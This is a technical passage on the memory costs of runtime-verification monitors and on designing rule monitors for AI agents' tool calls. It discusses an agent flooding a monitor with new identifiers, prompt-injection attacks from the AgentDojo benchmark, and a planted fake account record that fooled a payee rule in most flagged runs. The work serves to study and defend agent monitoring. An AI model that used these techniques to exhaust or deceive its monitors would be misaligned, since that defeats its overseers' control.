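Luo, Zhang and colleagues, in *RV-Monitor*, report that this extra memory had become the main remaining bottleneck in JavaMOP. They wanted to check 179 rules about Java's standard library together, and JavaMOP built separate trees for each rule. Luo and colleagues merged trees of the same rule that begin with the same kind of object, which reduced six trees to three for the rule about maps, collections and iterators. They also made the monitor keep a single reference to each object instead of many. One benefit is that the monitor can skip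 an event for all rules at once if it isn't a creation event and none of its objects has a reference on record.

With all the rules active, the average slowdown across 14 benchmark programs fell from 364% to 140%. Most of the improvement came from one program, xalan, where the slowdown fell from 2,968% to 97%. Without xalan, the average fell from 163% to 143%, and one other program ran much slower than before. Xalan is still the most relevant case here because it creates many instances and uses each only once, the same pattern an agent would produce by flooding a monitor with new objects.

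RV (JavaMOP's successor) and RV-Monitor both cache recently used instances, because ordinary programs tend to use the same object several times in a row. If each event names a new object, the cache never contains the right instance, so measurements on ordinary workloads will tend to underestimate the time per event during a flood.

Poor data structures can make a monitor too slow to use long before it runs out of memory. Luo and colleagues also tested MOPBox, a monitor that lacks indexing trees and several other efficient data structures. With one rule active, ten of the 14 programs took more than ten minutes, although each takes at most 11 seconds without monitoring. The researchers note that other design differences may have contributed.

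### Monitors that re-read the trace

The monitors above update a summary state at each event and then discard the event. A monitor can instead keep the whole trace and evaluate the rule on it at every decision, roughly as in *Soteria*. In theory this works for any rule, and Roşu and Chen show how to construct such a monitor.

*VIGIL*, the agent monitor by Li and colleagues, turns each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a success or failure status, and a bounded excerpt of the output. Before a call runs, VIGIL translates that call and the trace so far into logical facts, including the order of the events, and translates each rule into a requirement on those facts. An SMT solver, which determines whether logical constraints can all be true together, then checks the facts against each requirement. If it finds a contradiction, VIGIL blocks the call and identifies the event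 at fault.

In VIGIL's policy language, the payee rule would be a *precedence* statement, which allows one kind of event only after another. Every transfer in the trace must follow at least one suitable event. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) also defines compliance over the whole trace, which complies if it and the rule are satisfiable together.

A recorded trace grows with the number of events, while a summary grows with the number of objects or combinations. If an agent reads the same ten files a million times, a summary holds ten records and a trace holds a million entries. But for rules about pairs, the trace can be much smaller than the summary. In the 25-second example above, fewer than 13,000 new objects produced 40 million instances. If each object appeared in only a few events, a recorded trace would probably take up tens of megabytes.

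Saving memory this way takes more time, because the monitor must work out at each decision what a summary would already contain. VIGIL's definition of the facts includes the order of every pair of events. Writing out all these pairs produces 4,950 facts for 100 events and about 50 million for 10,000. A precedence statement likewise compares each relevant event with all the earlier ones. The solver may avoid much of this work, so finding out how the time actually grows requires measurements.

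Li and colleagues measured an average of 4.38 seconds per run on 152 labelled agent runs:

| Stage | Average time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Turning tool calls into events and facts | 0.063 s | 1.4% |
| Translating the written policy with a language model | 4.05 s | 92.5% |
| Checking the rules with the solver | 0.27 s | 6.2% |

The paper finds that longer runs take no longer to check, but its evidence mainly concerns the translation stage. The language model receives the run's vocabulary, such as its tools and argument names, which levels off at around 10 KB because later events mostly repeat earlier terms. Total checking time also stays stable, but translation makes up so much of it that growth in the solver's time would hardly show. Doubling the solver's time would raise the total by only 6%. For the solver alone, the paper reports only an average, with no breakdown by trace length.

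The solver matters more in live use than its share of the total time suggests. Li and colleagues recommend storing the translated policy for reuse, which would remove the slowest step and leave the solver as the main source of delay. That delay also recurs at every check. Even at a constant 0.27 seconds, 1,000 checks would add four and a half minutes to a run, and later checks would cover longer traces.

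The vocabulary also might not level off for an agent that keeps creating objects, because VIGIL's formal definition of a run's vocabulary includes argument values, and each new file path or account number is a new value. Anyone considering a monitor of this type should time the solver separately at, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 events, ideally once with a fixed set of objects and once with a new object in every event.

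## Choosing rules that can be checked in bounded memory

For some rules, the monitor's memory has to grow with the number of objects, whatever algorithm it uses. A short proof shows this for every rule of the form "use only what was registered earlier". The payee rule has this form, since a lookup registers a payee and a transfer uses one.

### A lower bound on memory

Suppose there are n possible identifiers, and consider two traces, one that registers exactly the identifiers in a set S and one that registers exactly those in a different set T. Some identifier x belongs to only one of the sets, say S. If the next event is use(x), the rule allows it after the first trace and forbids it after the second.

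If the monitor were in the same state after both traces, it would give use(x) the same verdict both times, and one of them would be wrong. An exact monitor therefore needs a different state for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets, which takes n bits.

The proof does not depend on how the monitor works, so it applies to monitors that store summaries, recorded traces or compressed tables. No fixed amount of memory is enough if the number of identifiers is unlimited.

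For a short list of identifiers, n bits is very little. A monitor that only ever has to deal with 50 payees can manage with 50 bits. For 64-bit account numbers, one bit per possible number would take about 2.3 million terabytes, but the monitor only has to distinguish the sets that can really occur. If a million account numbers have been registered, the minimum is the logarithm of the number of ways to choose a million numbers out of 2⁶⁴:

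log₂ C(2⁶⁴, 10⁶) ≈ 10⁶ × (64 − log₂ 10⁶ + log₂ e) ≈ 10⁶ × (64 − 19.9 + 1.4) = 45.5 million bits

That is about 45.5 bits per identifier, or 5.7 MB in all. It takes less than 64 bits per identifier because the monitor has to store only the set of identifiers, not the order in which they arrived.

This is a small amount of memory. With the 200-byte records assumed earlier, the same million payees would take 200 MB, about 35 times as much. Anyone building a monitor for the payee rule should probably start by storing a bare set of account numbers. At the theoretical minimum, a budget of 8 GB would hold about 1.85 billion identifiers and last 43 days at 500 new ones per second, compared with 22 hours for 200-byte records. But it would still run out. (Approximate storage can go below the minimum by accepting some wrong verdicts.)

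### Trace-length independence

A monitor is trace-length independent if its memory does not grow with the number of past events. In *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013) treat this as a basic requirement for a proper monitor and examine when it is possible.

A monitor can always check rules in bounded memory if they are written in propositional temporal logic, where events are plain names such as login and export. A program can translate the formula into a finite automaton before the run starts, and the monitor then stores only the automaton's current state. A complicated formula may produce a very large automaton, but events cannot make it larger.

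First-order temporal logic adds data and phrases such as "for every payee p". *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* points out that the monitor may then have to store more data values as the trace grows. This depends on the formula. In an example from Bauer and colleagues, each object x in an event p(x) creates a requirement that stays open until s(x) occurs. If one event contains p(1) and p(2), and the next contains p(3), p(4) and p(5), the monitor has to store all five numbers until the matching s events arrive. If they never arrive, the numbers stay in memory, and no other algorithm would avoid this.

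"Close every file you open" is a rule of this kind for an agent. Its second problem is that no finite trace can violate it, because the agent might still close the file later. A deadline helps with both problems. If the agent must close each file within an hour, the monitor can report a violation for any file still open at the deadline and then delete its record.

For formulas that do not force growth, Bauer and colleagues prove an upper bound on the size of their own monitor. It is at most proportional to:

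|σ|ᵈ × 2ᶜ

- |σ| is the number of actions in the current event, since their events can contain several actions at once.
- d is how deeply the "for every" phrases are nested: 1 for "for every payee", 2 for "for every payee and, within that, for every account".
- c is the number of parts of the formula, counting each part's negation as well.

The bound depends on the size of the current event but not on the length of the trace. If a lookup returns 1,000 payees as a single event and d is 2, the first factor is a million. A monitor should therefore limit the number of items in one event, even when its rules are safe over long traces.

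The wrong algorithm can also waste memory on a rule that does not need it. Bauer and colleagues compared their automata, on random traces of 100 events, with an older method that rewrites the formula after each event to express what remains to be satisfied. On one formula, the rewriting method could add the same redundant requirement at every event, while the automaton-based monitor stayed roughly constant in size. So if a monitor's memory grows in testing, the cause may be the algorithm rather than the rule.

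They also describe a rule that the monitor can check without storing any phone numbers. An Android app may text only the user's contacts, and the monitor queries the contact database whenever the app sends a message. The payee rule could work the same way if the monitor can check the bank's system for whether the user has ever paid a given account. The bank would then store the history, and the agent's lookups would add nothing to the monitor's memory. This changes the rule slightly, because a payee would count as known even if the agent had never looked it up. It is also safe only if the agent cannot add entries to the database.

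### Tests for bounded memory

As of 2013, Bauer and colleagues had not investigated whether an algorithm could decide, for any first-order formula, if growth in the monitor's memory is unavoidable. Database researchers already had such a test for a narrower language.

A *continuous query* is a database query that a system keeps answering as new data arrive. In *Characterizing memory requirements for queries over continuous data streams*, Arasu, Babcock and colleagues consider queries that combine conditions with "and", compare values arithmetically, and may compute aggregates such as sums. Their algorithm determines whether a query can run in bounded memory on every possible set of streams. They give a method for running the queries that can, which keeps a constant-sized summary of each stream, and for the others they identify streams on which the memory must grow in proportion to the stream's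 length.

The requirement to cover every possible stream suits an agent monitor, because the agent influences what data the monitor receives. A rule that uses little memory on ordinary traffic can still fail the test.

A monitor can check the rule "No transfer may exceed the largest amount approved so far" by storing one number. The rule "Every transfer must be for an amount that somebody approved earlier" requires it to store every approved amount, because any of them might match the next transfer. Such an equality check needs little memory only if there are few possible values. For example, if amounts are whole euros up to 1,000, then 1,000 bits are enough. *Bounded-Memory Criteria for Streams with Application Time* (2020), a later paper on streams with timestamps, describes a method that saves memory in the same two ways. It stores attributes with a bounded range, along with maximum and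 minimum values that it updates as data arrive.

Identifiers usually offer neither way out. There is no useful "largest" account number, and the range of possible numbers is enormous.

### Bounded lookback

Another condition applies to rules about changing numerical values, such as the latest bid in an auction. Felli, Montali and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces*, link two values whenever the rule compares them. A rule has *k-bounded lookback* if no chain of links through the trace is longer than k, not counting links between equal values. Informally, each value may depend only on a moving window of recent values.

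One example rule requires that x + y always be positive and that, at some point, the next value of x be more than twice the current y. Its comparisons span at most one step, so it has 1-bounded lookback. The rule "x must always increase" does not have bounded lookback, because its comparisons link each value to the one before it, all the way back to the start.

But a monitor can check that x always increases by storing only the latest x, so bounded lookback does not directly test how much memory a rule needs. It guarantees that a monitor can work out whether any continuation of the trace could still change the verdict, which no general method can do in the logic that Felli and colleagues use. Bounded lookback is one of several sufficient conditions for this. Another, which allows only simple comparisons such as x < y, covers the increasing rule.

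Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026), in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)*, extend bounded lookback to rules that also refer to a read-only database. Their running example is a buyer agent that receives ticket offers one at a time and must keep the cheapest ticket for a particular concert bookmarked. This rule lacks bounded lookback too, because it compares the prices of an unlimited number of tickets. But it satisfies a different condition, so the monitor needs only the current offer, the current bookmark and access to the prices. The amount it must store between offers does not grow with the number of tickets the agent browses.

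Neither paper gives a memory figure, but their procedures suggest one. Besides the database and the structures built from the rule, the monitor uses an automaton's state and the latest values of a fixed list of variables. Felli and colleagues show how to rewrite a comparison across m steps as comparisons between neighbouring steps, using m − 1 extra variables for each original one. A rule therefore needs only a fixed number of stored values if its author can write it with a fixed list of variables and comparisons across a fixed number of steps. The payee rule does not fit this form because its list of known payees has no fixed length.

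### Time windows

A time window limits how far back a rule looks, and its exact form affects how much memory the monitor needs. *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* (Gunadi and Tiu, 2013) describes a monitor built into Android to detect apps that gain access to a service through another app. Android can generate thousands of events per hour, so storing them all was impractical.

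If a condition must have held "within the last n seconds", the monitor needs only the timestamp of the latest occurrence, because if that one is too old, all the earlier ones are too. If the condition must have held "between m and n seconds ago", the monitor can need several timestamps. Suppose a payment needs an approval that is at least one hour and at most 24 hours old. The monitor has to keep the approvals from the last hour, because each will become valid later. Gunadi and Tiu note that a monitor that keeps such a list is not strictly trace-length independent.

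An older method tracks every possible subinterval of the window separately and is much worse. For two nested windows of ten seconds, measured in milliseconds, it produces about 25 × 10¹⁴ formulas. (At one bit each, that comes to more than 300 terabytes. The paper says only "more than 30 GB".)

Gunadi and Tiu also assume a finite set of apps. An agent can keep creating files, and a per-file rule needs a timestamp for every file with a relevant event in the window. The number of records is then at most the rate of distinct identifiers multiplied by the length of the window. With 200-byte records and a 24-hour window, this gives:

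| Distinct identifiers per second | Records in the window | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.2 million | 0.24 GB |
| 500 | 43 million | 8.6 GB |
| 10,000 | 864 million | 173 GB |

A window bounds memory only if something also bounds the rate of new identifiers. For the monitor to stay within 8 GB, the agent may introduce at most 40 million identifiers in any 24 hours, or about 460 per second on average. The limit should apply to identifiers, not tool calls. If the rate cannot be limited, a shorter window reduces memory use proportionally. At 500 identifiers per second, a one-hour window takes 0.36 GB.

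Some windowed rules do not need a record for each object. Kekatos and colleagues include a rule against operating a device three times within six hours. The monitor only needs to keep the times of the last two operations. When the next one arrives, it checks whether the older was less than six hours ago.

They also tested a rule that requires consent within the 24 hours before an export. The monitor allowed the export when consent was 12 hours old, rejected it when consent was 48 hours old, and allowed it again once consent was renewed. They had to write these event logs themselves because none of the three agent benchmarks they studied records real times. The tests show that such rules can be expressed and checked, but not how well they work on real agent runs.

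Adding a window to an existing rule changes its meaning. With a 24-hour window, the payee rule would block a payment to a supplier that the agent looked up last week. This is a minor nuisance because the agent can repeat the lookup. But the same window would be dangerous for the rule "never send files to an address the user has blocked", because the monitor would discard its record of the block after a day. Windows are safer for rules in which a past event allows an action than for rules in which it forbids one.

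### Languages with memory known in advance

In a stream-based language such as RTLola, a rule consists of equations that compute new streams of values from incoming ones. For example, a running total is the previous total plus the current amount, so it needs one old value, while a comparison with the amount three transfers ago needs three. The compiler can work out from the equations how many old values each stream requires and calculate the total memory before the monitor runs. The rule writer therefore finds out before deployment if the total exceeds the state budget.

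Windows can also take a fixed amount of memory in such a language if the monitor recalculates them on a fixed schedule. A monitor that updates a 24-hour total every minute can keep one subtotal per minute, or 1,440 numbers in about 12 KB, however many transfers occur. But the total can be up to a minute out of date, so a blocking monitor might allow a few transfers too many.

The calculation works only if the number of streams and the size of each value are fixed, so a specification that creates a separate stream for each payee needs memory that depends on the data. Kekatos and colleagues chose a different type of monitor for their payee rule because they consider RTLola and the similar language TeSSLa good at numerical calculations but weaker at matching arbitrary payee names. These languages suit rules about amounts, rates and totals better than rules about which object an action concerns.

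### What giving up object identity costs

Removing the identifier makes many per-object rules checkable in fixed memory. For example, "no transfer to p without approval for p" becomes "no transfer without some earlier approval", which a monitor can check with one bit of state.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents 15 policies for AI agents, all of which can be checked by automata of fixed size. A ban on one tool needs two states. A policy that requires human review after each email draft needs three. If the agent has k steps to respond, the automaton needs k + 2 states, so a policy to anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it needs five. Evaluating the policies on 1,000 events took 4 milliseconds.

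This is limited evidence that agent rules in general fit in fixed memory. Xavier and colleagues wrote the policies themselves and made sure the policies used all seven forms in their language. They acknowledge that 15 policies from one research group are not a full survey of requirements.

Their policies also match events by features such as the tool's name, not by object, so they can miss real violations and report false ones. If the agent drafts one email and a human then reviews a different one, the policy is satisfied, although nobody has reviewed the new draft. If the agent drafts two emails before a human reviews both, the policy reports a violation because the second draft came before any review. Separately, the deployment policy as written requires an approval after each deployment and before the next one, so it would not stop an unapproved first deployment.

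The replay study by Kekatos and colleagues, published in November 2026, allows a rough comparison of rules with and without object identity. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks while some runs contain planted instructions. The researchers checked the benchmark's recorded runs with MonPoly, a monitor for first-order temporal logic with time limits. For the banking tasks, they compared the payee rule with a generic rule that every financial action needs an earlier approval. The results for the model GPT-4o, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

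| | Generic rule | Payee rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor stores | whether an approval has occurred | every known payee |
| Successful attacks flagged | 79.2% (75.7 to 82.3) | 70.0% (66.1 to 73.6) |
| Benign runs flagged | 44.0% (26.7 to 62.9) | 24.0% (11.5 to 43.4) |

The payee rule flagged fewer attacks than the generic rule, but also far fewer legitimate runs. However, there were only 25 legitimate runs, of which the generic rule flagged 11 and the payee rule six, so the 20-point difference comes from five runs. The attack figures are more reliable because they come from 576 successful attacks.

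Kekatos and colleagues also pooled 700 benign banking runs from many models. The payee rule cleared 75 runs that the generic rule had flagged. The reverse could not happen, because the payee rule can only fire where the generic rule also fires. The size of the improvement is therefore more useful than the very small p-value they report. Clearing 75 of 700 runs lowers the share of benign runs flagged by about 11 percentage points, roughly half the drop in the small sample.

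The comparison does not isolate the effect of object identity either, because one rule concerns approvals and the other concerns past payees. AgentDojo records no approvals, so the generic rule flagged every financial action, and a keyword search would have done the same. A one-bit rule might flag far fewer legitimate runs where users do approve actions. In τ-bench, a benchmark with more conversation between user and agent, 52.5% of the recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything.

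An attacker can also fool a rule that relies on object identity by imitating a record. When the researchers planted one line formatted like an account record, the monitor treated the attacker's account as a known payee in 94% of the 403 attacked runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to accept payees only from the result of a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer worked in any run, and the rates in the table stayed the same. The change also stops text in an email from adding records to the monitor. It would not help against an attacker who can forge a lookup or who controls the bank's tool.

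Even the payee rule flagged about a quarter of the benign runs, which is probably too many for automatic blocking. But a million payees fit in a few megabytes, so saving memory is a poor reason to replace it with the generic rule. Ignoring identity makes more sense for rules about pairs, or where the agent can create identifiers freely. There is often a compromise, such as tracking consent for each of 20 top-level folders instead of for each file. This takes only 20 bits, but consent for one file would then cover everything else in the folder.

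### Classifying a draft rule

The following procedure sorts a draft rule into one of three classes: fixed, window-bounded or unbounded.

1. List the events in the rule and the identifiers they carry. For each kind of identifier, find out how many distinct values the agent could cause to appear. If the possible values form a fixed list that the agent cannot extend, the rule is fixed. Calculate the memory for the whole list and check that it fits the budget.
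2. If there is no such list, imagine two histories that differ only in one object, as in the lower-bound proof. Look for a later event that the rule allows after one history and forbids after the other. If a few values are enough to predict every verdict, such as a count, a maximum or the last two timestamps, the rule is fixed.
3. If the monitor needs a separate record for each object, work out when that record stops affecting verdicts. If this happens after a set time, the rule is window-bounded, provided that something enforces a limit on new identifiers during that time. Multiply this limit by the size of a record, and use the formulas for pairs if the rule combines objects. Without an enforced limit, treat the rule as unbounded.
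4. If a record can matter indefinitely, the rule is unbounded. Try querying a trusted database, adding a deadline or window, or replacing objects with a fixed list of categories. Then classify the new version from the first step, and check whether it still prevents what the original was meant to prevent.

Applied to some of the rules above, the procedure gives:

| Draft rule | What the monitor must remember | Class |
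|---|---|---|
| Never call a certain tool | nothing beyond the verdict | fixed |
| No transfer above the largest approved amount | one number | fixed |
| No third use of a device within six hours | two timestamps | fixed |
| Pay only known payees, where the bank allows just 50 | 50 bits | fixed |
| Export a file only with consent for it in the last 24 hours | one timestamp per file with recent consent | window-bounded, if the rate has a limit |
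| Close each file within an hour of opening it | one timestamp per open file | window-bounded, if the rate has a limit |
| Pay only known payees, with no limit on their number | every known payee | unbounded |
| Never use an iterator after its collection has changed | the state of every iterator that may still be in use | unbounded |

A rule's class depends on the agent's tools as well as on the rule's wording. If the agent gets a tool for registering new payees, the list of 50 is no longer fixed, and the rule becomes unbounded without any change to its text. Rules are worth reclassifying whenever the agent gets a new tool.

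## Discarding records that can no longer affect a verdict

Programs can create any number of iterators, but they usually finish with each one quickly. Jin and colleagues counted 941,466 iterators in a run of the Java benchmark bloat, of which at most 19,605 existed at once. A monitor of UNSAFEITER that deleted each record as soon as its iterator was gone would need room for about 2% of them.

For a given rule, deleting records that cannot affect any later verdict is the only way to shrink a monitor's state during a run without changing its verdicts. Expiry after a set time and eviction under memory pressure also free memory, but they can remove records that later verdicts depend on.

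Java monitors rely on the language's *garbage collector*, which frees the memory of objects that the program can no longer reach. A program can use an object only through a reference to it, so once the last reference disappears, the object is *dead* and no later event can involve it. The monitor can then delete the records that have become useless as a result.

### How many objects have to die

If a rule concerns single objects, the monitor can delete a record when its object dies. A record for UNSAFEITER covers a collection and an iterator, which usually die at different times. Three Java tools use different tests to decide when they can delete such a record.

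JavaMOP discards a record only when every object in its combination is dead. This is safe because no later event can reach the record, but it wastes memory because collections tend to live much longer than their iterators. If a program keeps one list for its whole run and steps through it a million times, JavaMOP accumulates a million records. It also has to update all of them whenever the list changes, even though their iterators are dead and they can't lead to a violation.

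Tracematches checks which state a record has reached in the rule's automaton. For each state, it computes which objects must still be alive for a violation to be possible. This test is the most precise, but it only works for rules with a finite number of states. For example, a rule that every nested acquisition of a lock must have a matching release needs a stack, which can grow without limit.

RV, the tool that Jin and colleagues built, checks the type of the last event a record received to determine whether the record can be discarded. A rule has only a few event types even if it has infinitely many states, so this test also works for the lock rule. The test loses some precision because the same type of event can leave records in different states. RV has to allow for all of those states, so it may keep a record that Tracematches would delete.

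### Coenable sets, step by step

RV's test uses *coenable sets*. An event's coenable sets list the types of event that still have to follow it before a violation can occur. RV computes them from the rule alone, before the program starts. The forbidden pattern for UNSAFEITER is:

update\* create next\* update+ next

Until there is a violation, a record that can still match the pattern is in one of three states:

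- *no iterator*: update changes nothing, and create moves the record to *in use*.
- *in use*: next changes nothing, and update moves the record to *changed*.
- *changed*: further updates change nothing, and next is a violation.

The calculation starts by finding, for each state, the sets of event types that can lead to a violation. From *changed*, a call to next is enough, though more updates may come first, so the sets are {next} and {update, next}. From *in use*, at least one update and one next must follow, so the only set is {update, next}. From *no iterator*, all three types must follow, so the only set is {create, update, next}.

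An event's coenable sets are all the sets belonging to the states it can lead to. For example, update can leave a record in *no iterator* or in *changed*, so its coenable sets are those of both states. RV then replaces each event type in these sets with the objects it names: c and i for create, c for update, and i for next.

| Last event | What must still follow | Objects that must be alive | Liveness test |
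|---|---|---|---|
| create(c,i) | {update, next} | {c, i} | c and i are alive |
| update(c) | {next}, {update, next} or {create, update, next} | {i} or {c, i} | i is alive |
| next(i) | {update, next} | {c, i} | c and i are alive |

A record passes the liveness test if every object in at least one of its sets is alive. For update, this means "i is alive, or c and i are both alive", which simplifies to "i is alive".

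A call to `next` can also complete the pattern, with no further events needed. RV leaves out the empty set that this case would add. If RV included it, the test would always succeed after `next`, and RV would keep such records for as long as the program ran.

The iterator appears in every row of the table, so once it is dead, the test fails regardless of the last event. RV can then delete the record, even if the collection stays alive for hours, because every violation of this rule ends with a call to next, and a program cannot call next on a dead iterator.

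If only the collection is dead, whether the record is still needed depends on the last event. If that event was create or next, the monitor can discard the record, because a violation would need another update, which is no longer possible. If it was update, the monitor must keep the record, because a single call to next would break the rule.

### Finding the dead objects

An ordinary reference keeps an object alive. If a monitor stored ordinary references to the program's objects, the garbage collector could never free an object that has a record, and the program would run out of memory along with the monitor. Monitors such as JavaMOP and RV therefore use *weak references*, which give access to an object without keeping it alive. After the garbage collector frees the object, the weak reference returns null, so the monitor can detect that the object is dead.

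The monitor still has to find the affected records. Jin (2012), in *Making Runtime Monitoring of Parametric Properties Practical*, explains why doing this as soon as each object dies takes extra time or memory. The monitor keeps each record in several lookup tables. When an iterator dies, its own entries are easy to drop, but the table for collections still lists the record under the iterator's collection. To remove it from there immediately, the monitor must either search for that list, which takes time, or store a link to it in every record, which takes memory. Some of this work is also pointless because the whole list may soon be garbage.

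RV works lazily instead:

1. When an event makes RV use one of its tables, it also checks some of the table's entries for weak references that return null.
2. It applies the liveness test to every record under such an entry, and flags those that fail.
3. When it later updates or enlarges a table that holds flagged records, it drops them and moves the remaining records together.
4. Once no table holds a record, Java's garbage collector frees its memory.

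Java's own garbage collector adds a further delay because it does not collect objects until it needs space (Reger, 2017, *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis*). At any moment, then, the monitor's memory includes useless records, and a state budget has to leave room for them.

The h2 benchmark shows how large this effect might be. Under HASNEXT, a rule that a program must check whether an iterator has another element before asking for it, RV created 6.5 million records and flagged 6.0 million. It added 13% to the running time, but peak memory rose from 265 MB to 565 MB. Tracematches peaked at 268 MB but added 89% to the running time.

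If a rule requires something to happen eventually, a monitor should work out the final verdict before deleting a record. Suppose every file that a program opens must also be closed. If the file object is garbage-collected while the file is open, nothing can close the file any more, so the program has violated the rule. According to Reger, JavaMOP at first discarded such records without working out the verdict and missed violations, an error that its developers later fixed.

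### Avoiding useless records

Avoiding the creation of a useless record takes less work than finding and deleting it later. Chen, Meredith and colleagues introduced *enable sets* to do this in *Efficient Formalism-Independent Monitoring of Parametric Properties*. Enable sets are the counterpart of coenable sets, and list what must have happened before an event for that event to be part of a violation. Algorithm D, described earlier, uses them to skip useless pairs such as (c2,i1).

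But skipping records can cause false alarms, because the monitor also forgets the events that would have gone into them. Jin gives an abstract example, which fits a payment rule well. Suppose the forbidden pattern is a login to an account followed directly by a transfer from it to a payee, with no approval of the payee in between. The trace is:

login(a1), approve(p1), transfer(a1,p1)

This follows the rule. But approve is not part of the forbidden pattern, so the monitor creates no record for p1. When the transfer arrives, the monitor creates a record for (a1,p1) by copying the record for a1, which contains only the login. The new record then shows a login followed directly by a transfer, so the monitor wrongly reports a violation.

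Jin's solution stores timestamps. The monitor stores the time when it created the record for a1 and the time when it last skipped an event about p1. If the skipped event is more recent, the copy would be missing that event, so the monitor does not create the copy. The timestamps need memory too, though much less than full records for every possible pair.

Algorithm D also runs in PyMOP, a monitor for Python. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* compares it with three simpler online algorithms on 1,463 projects. Algorithm D was the fastest in 69% of them. Its mean lead was 58.5 seconds, but the median was only about one second. In 59% of the projects, all four algorithms finished within two seconds of one another. The technique therefore seems to save a lot of time in a minority of projects and very little in the rest, probably in part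 because only 12 of the 73 rules relate several types of object.

### The 2011 measurements

Jin and colleagues compared the three Java tools on a Pentium 4 computer with 2 GB of memory. The figures are old but still useful for comparing the methods. Newer measurements that isolate the effect of garbage collection are hard to find.

The researchers chose bloat as a difficult case because it uses iterators heavily. Under UNSAFEITER, it produced 81 million events. Of the 1.9 million records mentioned earlier, RV flagged 1.8 million, and Java's collector freed 1.6 million. Without monitoring, the program takes 3.6 seconds and 4.9 MB. With RV added, the earlier comparison of Tracematches and JavaMOP becomes:

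| Tool | Added running time | Total time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracematches | 19,194% | about 11.6 minutes | 7.7 MB |
| JavaMOP | 569% | 24 seconds | 147 MB |
| RV | 251% | 13 seconds | 79 MB |

RV beat JavaMOP on both time and memory. This makes sense because a useless record takes up space and adds work whenever the collection holding it changes. The choice between RV and Tracematches is a trade-off between memory and speed. Jin and colleagues say that RV could use less memory by removing records more actively, but would then run more slowly.

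The table overstates the overhead of prompt deletion, because Tracematches differs from RV in many other ways. The overhead measured for Tracematches also fell from 19,194% to 11,258% when Jin repeated the test for the 2012 thesis.

Someone who builds a monitor for an AI agent may reasonably prefer the slower, smaller design. Spread over 81 million events, the added time comes to about 0.1 microseconds per event for RV and 8.5 microseconds for Tracematches. Either is negligible if each of the agent's tool calls takes a second. A Java program that makes millions of calls per second needs a fast monitor, whereas an agent monitor probably has time to spare for keeping its memory small. (These are averages, so the slowest events still need a separate test.)

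Jin's thesis gives better evidence about garbage collection itself, because it adds one technique at a time to the same tool, a later version of JavaMOP. The figures are the percentages added to bloat's running time:

| Rule | No new techniques | With enable sets | Plus a cache | Plus garbage collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HASNEXT | 448 | 448 | 135 | 116 |
| UNSAFEITER | 769 | 769 | 400 | 251 |
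| UNSAFEMAPITER | out of memory | 1,091 | 920 | 178 |
| UNSAFESYNCCOLL | 735 | 712 | 487 | 212 |
| UNSAFESYNCMAP | 858 | 660 | 407 | 130 |

UNSAFEMAPITER is the version of UNSAFEITER for maps, and its records cover a map, a collection and an iterator. If a collection or map is synchronised, the last two rules require a program to synchronise its use of the iterators over it, so that only one thread uses them at a time.

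Garbage collection helps most with UNSAFEMAPITER, where two long-lived objects would otherwise keep each short-lived iterator's record in memory. It helps least with HASNEXT, whose records cover only an iterator and were already easy to delete. Enable sets make no difference to HASNEXT or UNSAFEITER because the first relevant event for each rule already involves every object the rule covers.

In the 2011 paper, RV flagged no records for the last two rules in any program. Java's collector still freed most of these records in bloat, including 3.7 million of the 4.1 million for UNSAFESYNCCOLL and nearly all of the 3.4 million for UNSAFESYNCMAP. Jin and colleagues don't explain why RV flagged none, but they mention that a record needs no flag if the table that holds it becomes garbage first.

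That probably happened here. UNSAFEITER needs a list of each collection's iterators because every update affects them all, and this list keeps an iterator's record in memory after the iterator has died. The two synchronisation rules depend on how the program creates and uses the iterator, so a monitor may not need such a list. Without one, everything that leads to an iterator's record can disappear when the iterator dies.

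The large improvements in the last column for these two rules are therefore hard to interpret. Jin attributes them to deleting the records of dead iterators, but judging by the flag counts, Java appears to have been deleting most of those records already. Some of the gain may come from lighter data structures, which Jin credits for the small improvement under HASNEXT.

### Records of objects that stay alive

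Even perfect garbage collection has to keep the records that live objects require. If a program stores a million iterators in a list and might still use them, the monitor has to keep a million records.

Keeping objects alive also uses the program's memory, so a limit on that memory indirectly limits the monitor's. But the monitor may need several times as much. If an iterator takes 32 bytes and its record takes 200, a program with 1 GB could keep about 31 million iterators alive, and their records would take more than 6 GB. A builder who relies on such a limit should first calculate the ratio of record size to object size, and use the formulas for pairs if the rule combines objects freely.

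Most agent monitors run outside the agent's process and receive identifiers as text, such as file paths, account numbers or web addresses. The agent can write the same text again at any time, so the monitor must always count the object as alive and can never use the liveness test to discard its record.

One PyMOP rule warns if a program checks whether it may access a file and then opens it, because an attacker could swap the file in between. The rule's published code adds each checked path to a set and searches the set when the program opens a file, but it never removes a path. This is reasonable for a testing tool, since the set disappears when the tests end, but in a monitor that runs for months, the set would keep growing.

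### When an identifier looks new again

A record can become useless even if its identifier may appear again. *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* describes how to detect this in DejaVu, a monitor for first-order past-time temporal logic. DejaVu gives each new data value a short binary number and stores sets of these numbers as compact graphs. It reserves one number to represent all values that have not appeared yet.

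DejaVu finds garbage by comparing each known value with that reserved number. If the two give the same results in everything the monitor has stored, the monitor can discard the value and reuse its number. If the value appears again, the monitor will treat it as new and still reach the correct verdict.

If an agent may write only to open files, the monitor must record f after open(f) to tell allowed writes to f from writes to files that aren't open. After close(f), a write to f is a violation, as it would be for a file that was never opened. The monitor can therefore delete the record, even though the path still exists and the agent may reopen it. Memory use then depends on how many files are open at once rather than how many the agent has ever opened.

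The payee rule gets no benefit, because no later event makes a known payee look unknown again.

DejaVu's comparison also shows that deleting a record as soon as its verdict is final can be a mistake. Under "no export from an account before a login to that account", an account's verdict is final after its first login. But if the monitor then deleted the record, it would treat the account as never having logged in and block the next export. A monitor can safely delete a record with a final verdict only if the identifier can never return or a new record would lead to the same verdicts.

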